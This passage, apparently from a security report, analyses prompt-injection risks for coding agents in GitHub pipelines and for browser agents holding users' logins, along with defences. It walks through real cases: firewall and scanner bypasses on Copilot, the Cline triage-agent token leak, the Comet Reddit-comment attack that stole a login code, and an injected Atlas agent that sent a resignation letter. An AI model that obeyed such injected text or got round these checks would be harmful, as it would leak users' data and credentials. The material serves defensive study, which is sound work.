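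Suppose an attacker plants a message in a project's test output, telling the agent to replace a secret signing key in the source code. The sub-agent that runs the tests reads the message but has no permission to write, so CapScope blocks the change. Another sub-agent can still write the legitimate repair. A single policy for the whole task could not block the attacker's change while allowing the repair, because the repair also requires permission to write source code.

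Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python projects, each with one bug. They placed injected instructions in five locations: the project's README, an instruction file called AGENTS.md, a skill, a source comment and the test output. The instructions called for plausible but unnecessary actions, such as running one of the project's own utilities. They tested each combination of project and location three times under each of four sets of permissions, for a total of 300 runs, all with the model Qwen3.5-flash.

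| Permissions | Attacks carried out | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| One fixed policy for all tasks | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy per task, shared by all sub-agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The fixed policy, which blocked familiar dangers such as `sudo` and access to SSH keys, made almost no difference because the injected actions resembled normal project work. With CapScope, the model was still fooled nearly as often, attempting the injected action in 34 of 75 runs, but the host blocked nearly all of these attempts. The three attacks that succeeded all came through AGENTS.md. According to Bouras and colleagues, such attacks get through when a permission is broader than the subtask needs, or when injected text influences how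 the main agent delegates the work.

Runs with CapScope took more than twice as long on average as runs with no added restrictions. Five runs that reached the 15-minute limit raised the mean, and the median was 208 seconds. Part of the extra time came from the model repeating blocked actions, which a person watching might have stopped. The agent completed four fewer repairs with CapScope than without restrictions, and in two of its seven failures the initial proposal had left out a permission the repair needed. Such omissions could be a bigger problem in larger tasks, which the experiment did not include.

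CapScope also doesn't control what a permitted command does once it starts. In the signing-key example, an attacker who can plant a test file doesn't have to persuade the model, since `pytest` runs the file's code and that code could replace the key. To prevent this, the sub-agent that runs the tests would also need a sandbox in which the source folder is read-only.

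## What can a pull-request agent change, and who can steer it?

A pull-request agent changes a copy of a project on a remote machine, and the change joins the main code only when somebody merges it. People with write access usually start the agent, but a stranger can steer it by writing an issue that it later reads. The possible damage depends on which tokens and secrets the remote machine holds.

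On GitHub that machine is a runner, a temporary computer that carries out a project's workflows, which are lists of automated steps triggered by events such as a new pull request. Workflows test the code and often publish it, so projects store secrets for them, such as the token needed to release a new version of a package. GitHub also gives each workflow a token for the repository itself. Someone who can run code on a runner may be able to take any secrets and tokens it holds.

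### From issue to merge with Copilot

GitHub lets only people with write access start Copilot's cloud agent, and never shows it comments from anyone else. But the agent reads any issue a maintainer assigns to it, even if a stranger wrote it. GitHub removes hidden characters and HTML comments so that the agent doesn't receive text the maintainer couldn't see. A maintainer who skims a long bug report can still miss a visible instruction meant for the agent.

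The agent works on a temporary machine for at most 59 minutes, according to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*. It can read and edit the whole repository, including files that an administrator has told Copilot to ignore. It starts with two tool servers, one for GitHub and one that operates a browser. By default the GitHub server can access only the repository the agent is working on. This would prevent the kind of private-repository leak that Invariant Labs demonstrated, but owners can widen the server's access.

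The agent can push changes to only one branch, a separate line of work within the repository. GitHub normally creates a new branch for the task, but if somebody mentions `@copilot` on an existing pull request, the agent can push to that pull request's branch instead. The agent cannot run `git push` or other Git commands directly, and the repository's branch rules also apply to it.

Before the agent finishes, GitHub scans the new code for known kinds of vulnerability, checks new dependencies against a database of security warnings, and searches for passwords and keys. Copilot's code review tool also reviews the code, and the agent tries to fix any problems. In June 2026, GitHub extended the scans to other companies' agents and credited the scans with preventing "hundreds of potential security leaks and vulnerabilities" since October 2025 (*Security validation for third-party coding agents*,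 2026). Such scans are good at finding recognisable mistakes, but they would probably miss a plausible but wrong change, such as one that raises the number of failed logins a site permits.

Many projects run their workflows as soon as a pull request arrives. For Copilot's pull requests, GitHub waits to run them until someone with write access has reviewed the code and clicked a button. Owners can turn this pause off, but then code that nobody has read could run with access to the project's secrets.

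A person then has to review and merge the change. Copilot cannot mark its own pull request as ready for review, approve it or merge it. The developer who requested the work may approve it, but GitHub doesn't count that approval towards the number the repository requires. This prevents a developer from using the agent to avoid a colleague's review. If the repository requires no approvals, the developer can merge the change alone.

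Copilot has also signed its commits, the saved changes that make up a pull request, since April 2026. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) presents the signature as evidence that the agent made the commit and that nobody has altered it. But an agent that followed a stranger's instruction would sign its commits in the same way. The session log linked in each commit message is more useful for checking whether a stranger steered the agent, because it records what the agent did.

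### What the firewall covers

A firewall limits which internet addresses Copilot can reach. By default it allows the addresses Copilot needs to work with GitHub and a list of sites that distribute software packages and containers. If the firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request with the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. A reviewer who doesn't recognise the address should check the session log before merging.

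GitHub says the firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its shell tool, not tool servers or the setup steps that an owner writes to prepare the machine. It warns that sophisticated attacks may get past the firewall and that nobody should treat it as a comprehensive solution.

The gap for tool servers is probably more serious, because the model writes the calls to them after it has read the issue. If an owner connects a server for the company's chat system, an injected instruction could make the agent send out private code through that server, bypassing the firewall. The setup steps run before the agent starts work, so an issue can't influence them in this way, but a malicious package installed during setup could contact any address.

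The researcher Aonan Guan tested these protections with colleagues at Johns Hopkins University. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports that he bypassed the firewall, the secret scanner and a filter on sensitive settings, and exposed four credentials. The attacker didn't need write access, but a maintainer had to assign the malicious issue to Copilot. GitHub first called the finding a known limitation of the architecture, then reopened the report and paid a $500 bounty. In March 2026 it published plans to narrow the scope of secrets and add an outbound firewall for all of GitHub Actions, its automation service.

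### When no person starts the task

Since June 2026, Copilot's cloud agent has also been able to start by itself. A user writes a task once and chooses when it should run, which GitHub calls an automation. GitHub's *Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) gives the examples of labelling every new issue and trying to fix failing tests each night. A new issue or a new or updated pull request can start an automation. In August, GitHub added comments as a trigger (*Trigger Copilot automations with comments*, 2026).

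A maintainer who assigns an issue to the agent has at least seen it, but an automation may start the agent before any maintainer has read the issue. To reduce the risk, automations ignore events caused by people without write access unless the user opts in, according to GitHub's *About Copilot automations*. They are also available only in private and internal repositories, which most strangers can't reach. A stranger's text can still reach the agent, for instance when a support worker with write access pastes a customer's complaint into an issue. GitHub would treat that issue as coming from a trusted user.

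Limiting an automation's tools offers better protection in such a case. If the automation can only label issues, an injected instruction can do little more than apply the wrong label. The same instruction could do much more harm in an automation that can push code.

Automations are harder for administrators to supervise than ordinary tasks. Anyone with write access can create an automation, and by default only its creator can see it. GitHub doesn't store automations with the code, so colleagues don't review their instructions in a pull request. Colleagues can see the sessions an automation starts, so an administrator looking for a risky automation has to work backwards from its sessions. Shared automations, which GitHub has begun to roll out, may make this easier for teams that use them.

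Some ordinary controls still apply. GitHub attributes an automation's pull requests to its creator, who can't approve them. Workflows still don't run until a person allows them, which also prevents one automation's pull request from setting off a chain of workflows.

### How other remote agents differ

Codex's cloud agent starts work with no secrets and, by default, no internet access. Copilot can reach the sites on its allowlist from the start and can use any secrets the owner has configured for it. Codex's approach leaves an attacker who injects instructions with less to steal and no obvious place to send it. But if the agent discovers partway through a task that it needs another package, it can't download it.

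Agents also differ in whose name appears on their work. Copilot and Cognition's Devin each have a bot account, according to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026). Pull requests from Codex, Cursor and Claude Code appear under the name of the developer who started the agent. A team rule requiring extra review for everything a bot account opens would not cover a pull request from Codex, because it looks like the developer's own work.

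Developers can give Devin work through Slack, a workplace chat service, or through a web page, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). Who can steer the agent may therefore depend partly on who belongs to the chat channel.

The single-branch limit described above is a feature of Copilot's cloud agent. Before a team connects Devin, Cursor's cloud agents or Google's remote agent Jules, it should check which branches the agent's token can push to. The team can also protect the main branch with repository rules, which don't depend on the agent's vendor.

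### Agents in a team's own pipeline

A team can also run a terminal agent, such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI, as a step in its own workflows. The team then decides what starts the agent, which tools it has and which secrets are on the runner. A common job is triage, where the agent reads and labels new issues. Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue on most public projects, so strangers write much of the agent's input. Nobody is present to answer an approval prompt, and the trust dialogs a person would see when opening a folder don't appear.

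*PromptPwnd*, by Daelman of the security company Aikido, described this pattern. It reported that the pattern affected at least five unnamed Fortune 500 companies and Google's repository for Gemini CLI. The triage agent there had access to an API key for the model, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token that could change issues and pull requests. Aikido used a private copy with test credentials to show that a malicious issue could get the agent to publish them. Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report.

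By default, the ready-made versions of Claude Code and Codex for GitHub workflows run only when somebody with write access triggers them. Some public projects turn this restriction off, because a triage agent is of little use to them if it can't handle issues from outsiders. Daelman found that once a workflow let anyone trigger Claude Code, an attacker could almost always leak a privileged token. Leaving the issue's text out of the agent's instructions didn't help, because the agent could look up the issue with its tools. Codex was vulnerable only if the team had also weakened a second setting.

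#### The Cline release

In February 2026, somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program after a triage agent left the project's publishing credentials exposed. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives the company's account.

Cline had added the agent, which ran on Claude, on 21 December 2025. Any GitHub user could trigger it by opening an issue, and it could run shell commands. The workflow's token could only read the code and write to issues, but the workflow shared a cache (a store of files that speeds up later runs) with the workflow that published nightly releases. An attacker who controlled the triage agent could plant files in the cache to be loaded by the release workflow, which had access to the publishing credentials.

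Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the problem privately on 1 January. Cline addressed it only after he made it public on 9 February, removing the workflow within 30 minutes. While replacing its credentials, the company deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. When it checked npm's management page, the page showed no active tokens. On 17 February, somebody used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0, which installed a separate AI agent called OpenClaw on users' machines. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later.

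About 4,000 downloads occurred in that time, according to the blog post quoted in LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). The number of machines may be smaller, as with other download counts. Rizwan calls the added software benign, since OpenClaw is a legitimate project and the Cline program itself was unchanged. The blog post describes OpenClaw as an agent with full system access that nobody had agreed to install. The attacker chose to do little harm, and could have used the same token to publish something much worse.

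The attacker probably got the token through the triage agent, but SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the exact method.

Cline has removed its AI triage workflows. Rizwan compares giving a model a shell in a workflow that reads untrusted text to "giving every GitHub user shell access". Workflows that handle publishing credentials no longer use the cache. Cline has also stopped keeping long-lived npm tokens, and its release workflow now proves its identity to npm each time it publishes. This leaves no stored token to steal, although an attacker who took over the release workflow could still publish while it ran. Every release now carries a record of the source code and workflow run that produced it.

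#### Later findings

The vendors' own pipelines had similar weaknesses. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (July 2026) reported tests by Elad Meged of Novee Security on repositories owned by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

- Anthropic's pipeline gave up secrets. Anthropic fixed each problem and paid a bounty, but Meged kept finding new ones, and in the last round he recovered secrets despite all the earlier fixes.
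- Google's pipeline did not enforce a restriction that the operator had set. The flaw was part of an advisory with a severity score of 10.0, the maximum.
- In OpenAI's workflow, one agent could leave behind a file that a second agent then trusted.

The vendors have since issued fixes, according to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*, but Novee found similar set-ups in more than 100 public repositories. Guan's group had also obtained keys from two other products that run in GitHub workflows, Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review and Google's Gemini CLI Action. Anthropic rated the flaw in its product 9.4 out of 10.

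*Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, November 2026) described a route from the workflow that labels Codex's issues towards the published Codex package. A malicious release could have reached developers who install Codex from npm. Like the Cline compromise, the route involved a triage agent and a shared cache. More than eight months earlier, Cline had publicly explained what went wrong in its own case.

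These later cases were researchers' tests, and Aikido, Novee and Depi (the company that published Worty and Madder's report) all sell security products. The tests show that the attacks were possible but not how many projects remain exposed.

The researchers disagree about the underlying cause. CyberScoop reports Daelman's view that the flaw is rooted in the architecture of most AI models. Meged regards prompt injection as only the delivery mechanism, and blames the software around the model for approving a command as safe and then publishing its output. Both are right about part of the problem, but a project can't make Claude or Gemini immune to injected text. It can act only on the part Meged describes, which it can do immediately by taking the publishing token off the runner.

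Meged also criticises paying a bounty for each bug, because a vendor can then treat each finding as closed without changing the design. He prefers the response from Google, which described its fix as a change to the trust model.

### GitHub's design for agentic workflows

GitHub's Agentic Workflows offer a more restricted way to run an agent in a pipeline. A team describes a task in ordinary language, and a tool converts the description into a standard GitHub workflow. GitHub (2026) released the feature as a public preview in June and has since made it generally available.

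GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) starts from the assumption that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, and will misuse the channels it is allowed to use. The design therefore divides the work into separate jobs with different permissions. GitHub gives the example of an agent that looks for risky changes in a project's dependencies and comments on an issue:

| Job | What it does | Permissions |
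|---|---|---|
| Activation | Checks who started the workflow and cleans the input | Not specified in the example |
| Agent | Runs the model in an isolated container | Read the repository |
| Detection | Checks the agent's output for signs of an attack | None |
| Comment | Posts the comment | Write to issues |

The agent can propose a comment but can't post it. If an injected instruction told it to push code, it would lack permission, and no later job would push the code either, because the team didn't list that among the permitted outputs. GitHub says a proxy holds the tokens and adds them to the agent's requests, so the agent never sees them. Teams can also preview a workflow's outputs before allowing it to write anything.

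This would have prevented the leak that Aikido demonstrated in Google's repository, if the agent really could not reach the tokens. It gives less protection to private data that the agent is allowed to read. Levi's *GitLost* reported that an outsider could get an agentic workflow to reveal data from an organisation's private repositories by posting an issue in a public one. *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) explains that the workflow had permission to read every repository in the organisation, and that the agent put the private data in a public comment. Cross found no confirmed case of anyone using the attack outside research.

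The agent in that test met all three of Willison's conditions without needing to write any code. It was allowed to post comments, so the detection job was the only check that could keep private data from being posted on the public page, and that check depends on interpreting what the text means. A narrower token would have prevented this leak, as it would have prevented the earlier one through GitHub's tool server.

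### Review as the last barrier

The person who decides whether to merge a pull request is the last barrier to a flaw in the code itself. The best data on this comes from AIDev, a collection of 932,791 pull requests by coding agents. Most studies use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 fairly popular repositories, opened between December 2024 and July 2025. It covers both remote agents and those on developers' own machines, but leaves out Jules.

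*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) counted how many of these pull requests the projects merged.

| Agent | Pull requests | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 82.59% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65.22% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59.04% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 53.76% |
| Copilot | 4,970 | 43.04% |

In total, about 71% were merged. Differences in merge rate between agents are a poor guide to the quality of their code. A developer who runs Codex can discard a bad result before opening a pull request, whereas assigning an issue to Copilot led straight to a pull request, so failures stayed on record. The kind of task also matters. Projects merged 84% of documentation changes across all agents, but only 38% of Copilot's new features. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) ranked the agents differently. It put the odds of a merge for Claude's pull requests at 3.6 times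 those for Copilot's and 7.1 times those for Devin's, and found no significant difference between Claude and Codex.

Far fewer pull requests were visibly reviewed than were merged. According to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, 39.7% of the same 33,596 pull requests drew a review or comment from an account other than the author's, and 24.2% had at least one formal review. Since about 71% were merged, at least 44% of the merged changes had no review or comment from another account, and at least about two-thirds had no formal review. These are minimums because some of the pull requests that drew reviews or comments were never merged.

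Developers may still have read the code. Codex opened about 65% of these pull requests, and it works through the account of the developer who launched it, who may have read every line and merged the change without writing a comment. But a comment from another account is weak evidence of a careful review, and the account may belong to a bot. The data is also more than a year old, so it describes earlier models and fewer pull requests than maintainers see now.

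Still, in many of these projects only one person had to approve a change, often the person who had asked for it and wanted it finished. Later testing might reveal an accidental bug, but a malicious change is harder to catch because the attacker can ask for something that looks like part of the task. The agent's commit messages may not help the reviewer much either, since the model that wrote them had processed the same injected text.

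GitHub now lets Copilot do part of the review as well. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's automatic code review to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own cloud agent. In September, GitHub announced that Copilot's approval can count towards the number a repository requires (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). This is off by default, and new commits cancel the approval, as they would with a human reviewer.

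The announcement makes no exception for code that Copilot's own agent wrote. In a repository that requires one approval and has turned the feature on, the developer who requested the work might therefore be the only person who sees it before the merge. Copilot's review can catch ordinary mistakes, but the reviewer, like the agent, is a language model reading text an attacker may have influenced, so both could fail in the same way.

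Administrators can choose which files Copilot may approve. Documentation is a reasonable place to start, because errors there usually do less damage than bad code. Workflow files and build scripts need a human reviewer most, since they can run with the project's secrets and small changes to them are easy to miss.

Human reviewers also have limited time. GitHub reports that maintainers are seeing more low-quality contributions, and it now lets projects limit how many pull requests a person without write access can have open at once. The limit doesn't apply to a project's own developers, who can start as many agents as their budget allows and leave a colleague to review the results.

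## What can a browser agent do with the user's logins?

A browser agent can do almost anything on a website that the user could, because it usually works in sessions where the user has already logged in. It can read mail, edit shared documents and post under the user's name without knowing any passwords. It can also carry information from one site to another, which browsers do not let websites do by themselves.

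### How an agent reads and operates a page

An agent can read a page in three main ways, and many products combine them. It can read the document object model (DOM), the structure in which the browser keeps the page's text, links, buttons and form fields. It can read the accessibility tree, a shorter description that browsers produce for screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people. The tree gives each element's role and label, such as a button labelled "Send", and omits most of the layout. Or it can take a screenshot, from which the model works out where to click. Screenshots help with maps and charts, but they also capture anything private visible in the tab.

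The host turns the model's tool calls into clicks, keystrokes and page loads. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* lists the extension's permissions, which let it read page text directly and click, type and take screenshots through Chrome's debugger, an interface developers normally use to test websites.

The agent and the user may therefore see different things. The DOM can contain text the user can't see, such as white letters on a white background. It also holds whatever the user has typed. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) reports, among other risks, that an agent may be able to read a password the screen shows only as dots.

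### Why the agent needs no password

When someone logs in to a site, the site gives their browser a cookie, a short piece of text that the browser sends back with every request. The site treats any request with that cookie as the user's. The agent's clicks send the same cookie, so the site usually can't distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, users remain responsible for everything Claude does in their browser, including messages and purchases.

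Some products can log in to other sites without showing the model a password. Google's password manager can sign Gemini in once the user agrees, and 1Password does the same for Claude. An injected instruction can't steal the password but can still make the agent misuse the access it gives, as with Copilot CLI's placeholder for the Git token.

A logged-in email account is the most valuable session for an attacker, because many sites send login codes and password-reset links by email. An agent that can read the user's mail may be able to get into accounts the user hasn't opened in months.

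The extensions also have broad rights within the browser. According to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, Chrome may ask the user to let the extension read and change all their data on all websites, along with the browsing history of every device signed in to the same account. OpenAI's settings limit this access. By default, the agent asks for permission before using each new website and before each use of the browsing history, which can reveal search terms and the addresses of a company's internal pages.

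### Where the main products stand

OpenAI shut down Atlas in August 2026, but most of what its agent could do is now available in Chrome. OpenAI said that persuading people to change browsers was harder than adding features to the one they already used, according to BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser*. In October, OpenAI upgraded its Chrome extension so that ChatGPT can read the user's open tabs and, in Work mode, send messages, fill in forms and download files. The extension has about 7 million users, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*.

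Google launched auto browse, which lets Gemini operate Chrome, in January 2026. The Decoder's *Google's new Chrome AI agent is supposed to book trips* lists intended uses such as submitting expense reports, managing subscriptions and booking appointments, most of which require an account. At first, only subscribers to Google's two most expensive AI plans could use auto browse. *Chrome's auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Google extended it to the cheaper AI Plus plan in the United States and India on 4 December. Gemini's side panel can also connect to Gmail, Calendar and Drive, according to Google's *Get started with Gemini in Chrome*, so Gemini may have access to the user's mail even when it isn't open in a tab.

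Claude in Chrome is an extension available on all of Anthropic's paid plans. Comet, by the AI search company Perplexity, is a complete browser with an agent built in.

The table compares the logins that five of these arrangements can use. ChatGPT appears three times because OpenAI offers the agent in three kinds of browser.

| Arrangement | Logins the agent can use | How it gets access to a new site | As of |
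|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's Chrome extension | Those in the user's Chrome profile | Asks the user, unless they have turned this off | June 2026 |
| ChatGPT desktop app's own browser | Sites the user signs in to there | Asks the user, unless they have turned this off | 2026 |
| ChatGPT's cloud browser | Sites the user signs in to there | A second model checks sign-in requests for signs of phishing | 2026 |
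| Claude in Chrome | Those in the user's Chrome profile | An automatic check by default; asks before financial sites | November 2026 |
| Gemini's auto browse on a computer | Those in the user's Chrome profile | The user approves a plan, but Gemini chooses the sites; aims to ask before those with sensitive financial or health data | 2026 |

ChatGPT Work's cloud browser runs on OpenAI's machines. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* describes it as isolated from the tabs, cookies and passwords on the user's own computer. When Google's agent Gemini Spark uses the local browser, it can open every site the user is signed in to, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*.

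### The same-origin policy

An origin is roughly a website's address, such as `https://bank.example`. Under the same-origin policy, a browser doesn't let code from one origin read another origin's pages or stored data. If a user has a malicious page open in one tab and their bank's site in another, the malicious page can't read the balance. The policy also applies when one page displays another inside a frame, as many pages do with advertisements.

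The same-origin policy is meant to restrict the code in web pages, not the user, who can read an address in an email and type it into a shop's order form. The browser lets an agent read one tab and type in another, as it would let a person. A person would probably ignore a web page that told them to copy out their bank statement, but an agent might obey it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that in several products the policy is now only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

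Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven products in January and February 2026. On Atlas, they carried out a complete theft. The user had asked only for a summary, but a malicious page displayed another site in a frame and used the agent to copy the framed content into the attacker's form. Gemini in Chrome, Claude in Chrome and Comet met the preconditions for such an attack, so it could work on them if an injection succeeded, but the researchers did not show that one would.

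The attack also needs a target site that lets other pages embed it in a frame and doesn't restrict its cookies too tightly, which excludes many sites with sensitive data. But it can also work in reverse, with a malicious advertisement stealing from the page that displays it.

The other three products (Brave's Leo, Copilot in Microsoft Edge, and Firefox with Claude as its assistant) had stronger protection but could do less. The most restrictive products give the model limited information about a page in a fixed format, while the least restrictive operate the browser as a person would. Roesner and Kohlbrenner particularly warned against Claude in Chrome because, as an extension, it can insert its own code into web pages.

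Brave, Google and Microsoft sent what the researchers call thoughtful responses. OpenAI declined the report, saying it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection. Anthropic had not replied by April 2026.

### A comment and a mailbox

Suppose a user asks a browser agent to summarise a public forum thread about a faulty dishwasher. Their webmail is open in another tab. One of the comments tells AI assistants to find the user's latest message from their bank and post it as a reply in the thread. For the mail to leak, all of the following have to happen:

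1. The comment reaches the model, because nothing has filtered it out.
2. The model follows it as if the user had written it.
3. The agent opens the mailbox, where the user is signed in, and reads the message.
4. The agent puts the text somewhere the attacker can see it. It might post a reply, or open a web address that contains the text.
5. Neither the user nor an automatic check stops it in time.

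The same-origin policy doesn't prevent any of these steps, since the forum's code never accesses the mailbox. Preventing any one of them stops the leak, and most defences for browser agents target a particular step.

Brave, which makes a browser with its own AI assistant, demonstrated an attack of this kind on Comet in the summer of 2025. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes a Reddit comment that contained hidden instructions. The user only had to click Comet's summary button on the page. Comet's agent then looked up the email address of the user's Perplexity account, requested a login code, read the code in the user's Gmail and posted the address and code as a reply. Anyone who saw the reply in time could have taken over the account.

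Chaikin and Sahib attribute the flaw to Comet passing page text to the model without separating it from the user's request. Clearer separation would help with step 2, though a model can still follow text that the host has marked as untrusted. The agent also used its access to Gmail, which summarizing a Reddit page does not require. Chaikin and Sahib argue that browsers should keep such powers out of ordinary browsing.

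Perplexity acknowledged the report within two days and released a first fix, which proved incomplete. The problem appeared to be solved on 13 August, and Brave published its findings a week later. Further tests then showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully prevented this kind of attack. Brave reported the problem again, and its post doesn't mention a later fix.

### Later disclosures

Several other groups reported flaws in Comet between August and October 2025, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Brave found problems in more than one product. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib reported that pictures of a page can also carry instructions a person wouldn't notice, so relying on screenshots doesn't protect an agent from hidden text. They called the problem systemic to AI browsers. Willison said at the time that Brave's post didn't make clear whether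 the vendors had fixed the new flaws. Brave competes with these vendors, but the University of Washington's tests a few months later support its general point.

According to Sahib's *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations when it released Atlas. But Fortune (2025) reported that researchers soon manipulated Atlas's agent with a few words hidden in a shared Google document.

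OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that the company trained to find attacks on the Atlas browser agent. The attacking model writes an injection, tries it on a simulated copy of the agent, and revises it using a record of what the agent did and why. In one attack it found, a planted email contained instructions for the agent to resign on the user's behalf. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent a resignation letter to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

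In the same article, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company hopes to find attacks before criminals do and to make them harder to carry out. Models have improved since. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic reported that no attack on its Opus 5 model succeeded in browser tests, but only when extra protective software was switched on. Vendors still advise users to plan for a successful injection, mainly by limiting what the agent can reach.

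### What the defences cost

#### Fewer logins

An agent can't leak the user's mail if it isn't signed in to it, even if a comment misleads the agent. Atlas had a logged-out mode, which OpenAI recommended for tasks that didn't require an account. Anthropic suggests running Claude in a separate Chrome profile that has no access to banking, health or government accounts. ChatGPT's built-in and cloud browsers offer a similar separation.

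Keeping the agent logged out is the most dependable defence because it doesn't require software to detect an attack. It also rules out much of what people want a browser agent for, since a logged-out agent can compare hotels but can't change a booking or file an expense report. A separate profile is a reasonable compromise for someone who uses the agent on the same few sites every week, though they have to sign in twice.

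#### Permission for each site

A site permission can stop the agent at step 3, when it tries to move from the forum to the mailbox. In Claude's manual mode, the user approves a plan that names the sites Claude may use, and Claude must ask before opening any others. Companies can restrict Claude to a list of approved sites. The permission prompts interrupt the user, particularly in research tasks that involve dozens of sites. Users can avoid this by always allowing a site or turning the prompts off.

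Permission for a site covers everything on it, including text from strangers. This matters most for webmail, which meets all three of Willison's conditions by itself because it holds private data, anyone can send a message to it, and the agent can send messages from it. In OpenAI's resignation example, confining the agent to the user's mailbox would not have stopped the attack.

#### Confirmation before purchases and messages

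Google's Gemini hands control to the user to complete a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. Google says Gemini also "aims to" ask before it sends a message, submits a form or changes the user's data, but that wording doesn't guarantee that it will. In the forum example, asking for confirmation before replying would give the user a chance to notice the bank's message in the reply. However, the agent can't finish such tasks while the user is away.

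Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* says that Claude is not allowed to buy anything, create accounts or permanently delete files or messages, whatever permissions the user has given. But the extension's Chrome Web Store listing says that Claude will ask before making a purchase, which implies that it can make one. Users who want to be sure it can't can keep payment details out of the browser profile.

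The guide also prohibits "completing instructions from emails or web content". Software can block a payment page by its address, but no simple check can detect whether an action began with an instruction in an email. The prohibition therefore depends on the model recognising such instructions, which injection attacks are designed to prevent. Enforcing it strictly would also stop Claude from helping a user who asks it to follow the steps in a colleague's message.

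#### A second model and a list of sites

In Chrome's design, a separate model called the User Alignment Critic checks each action the agent's main model proposes before the browser carries it out (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*). The critic approves the action only if it serves the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web page text, so an attacker can't give it instructions directly. If the critic rejects an action, the main model tries another plan, and after repeated failures the main model can hand the task back to the user.

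A second component limits which origins a task may involve by keeping two lists for each session, one of origins the agent may read and one of origins where it may also click and type. Chrome doesn't show the model any frame whose origin is on neither list, which would hide most advertisements from it. The main model can propose a new origin, but a component that never sees web content has to approve it. When the model writes an address itself, Chrome allows only known public addresses, because an address can carry stolen data.

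In the forum example, a mailbox has nothing to do with summarising a thread, so Chrome should refuse to open it. The protection is weaker if the user asks the agent to answer a question in the thread using a receipt from their mail. The task then requires access to both sites and copying text from one to the other. The critic would have to distinguish the right email from the wrong one with very little information about either. The main remaining safeguard would be asking the user to confirm before the agent posts the reply.

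With these limits, Chrome will sometimes block a site that the task needs. Parker acknowledges that the balance is hard to get right and says Google began with a simpler version, which kept only the list of sites where the agent may act. About two months later, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Gemini in Chrome still met the preconditions for reading framed content, possibly because of this simpler version. Google Cloud now presents both the critic and the site limits as part of auto browse.

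#### Classifiers

Chrome also uses a classifier to check each page for injected instructions while the agent is working, and blocks actions based on content the classifier flags. Anthropic uses two classifiers, one for incoming content and one for every action Claude is about to take.

Claude's side panel uses an automatic mode by default on most plans. In this mode, the check on actions has access to the latest screenshot, so it can evaluate an action in context, which Chrome's critic mostly can't. But the screenshot may contain an attacker's text, which could mislead the check as well as the agent.

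Classifiers interrupt the user less than any other defence, which is probably why vendors increasingly rely on them. Like the one in Cursor, they can flag something harmless or miss something harmful. Anthropic's checks also use more of the user's allowance than the other modes do, and Anthropic may keep a copy of the screenshot.

### Pages that offer their own tools

WebMCP is a proposed web standard, developed by engineers at Google and Microsoft, that lets a web page offer tools directly to a browser agent. The page's code describes each tool much as a tool server does in MCP. For example, an airline's page might offer a tool called `search_flights` that takes two airports and a date. The agent can call this tool instead of finding and filling in the search boxes, and the page's code runs the search and returns the results.

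This should make agents faster and less likely to press the wrong button. It could also reduce the untrusted text they read, because the tool can return a list of flights without the surrounding advertisements. The tool runs inside the page and uses the user's existing session with that site. The same-origin policy still applies to the page's code, so the airline's tool can't open the user's mailbox.

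WebMCP lets any site that the agent visits supply tool descriptions, whereas with an ordinary tool server, the user or an administrator has at least chosen the server. Invariant Labs demonstrated tool poisoning with a server that the user had to connect, but with WebMCP the attack requires only that the agent visit a page.

A site could also design a tool that collects more information than it needs. If a hotel's booking tool has an argument for the guest's date of birth, and the model has just read that date in another tab, the model may fill it in. The site would then have the date without having injected an instruction, because the model only completed the form as the site described it.

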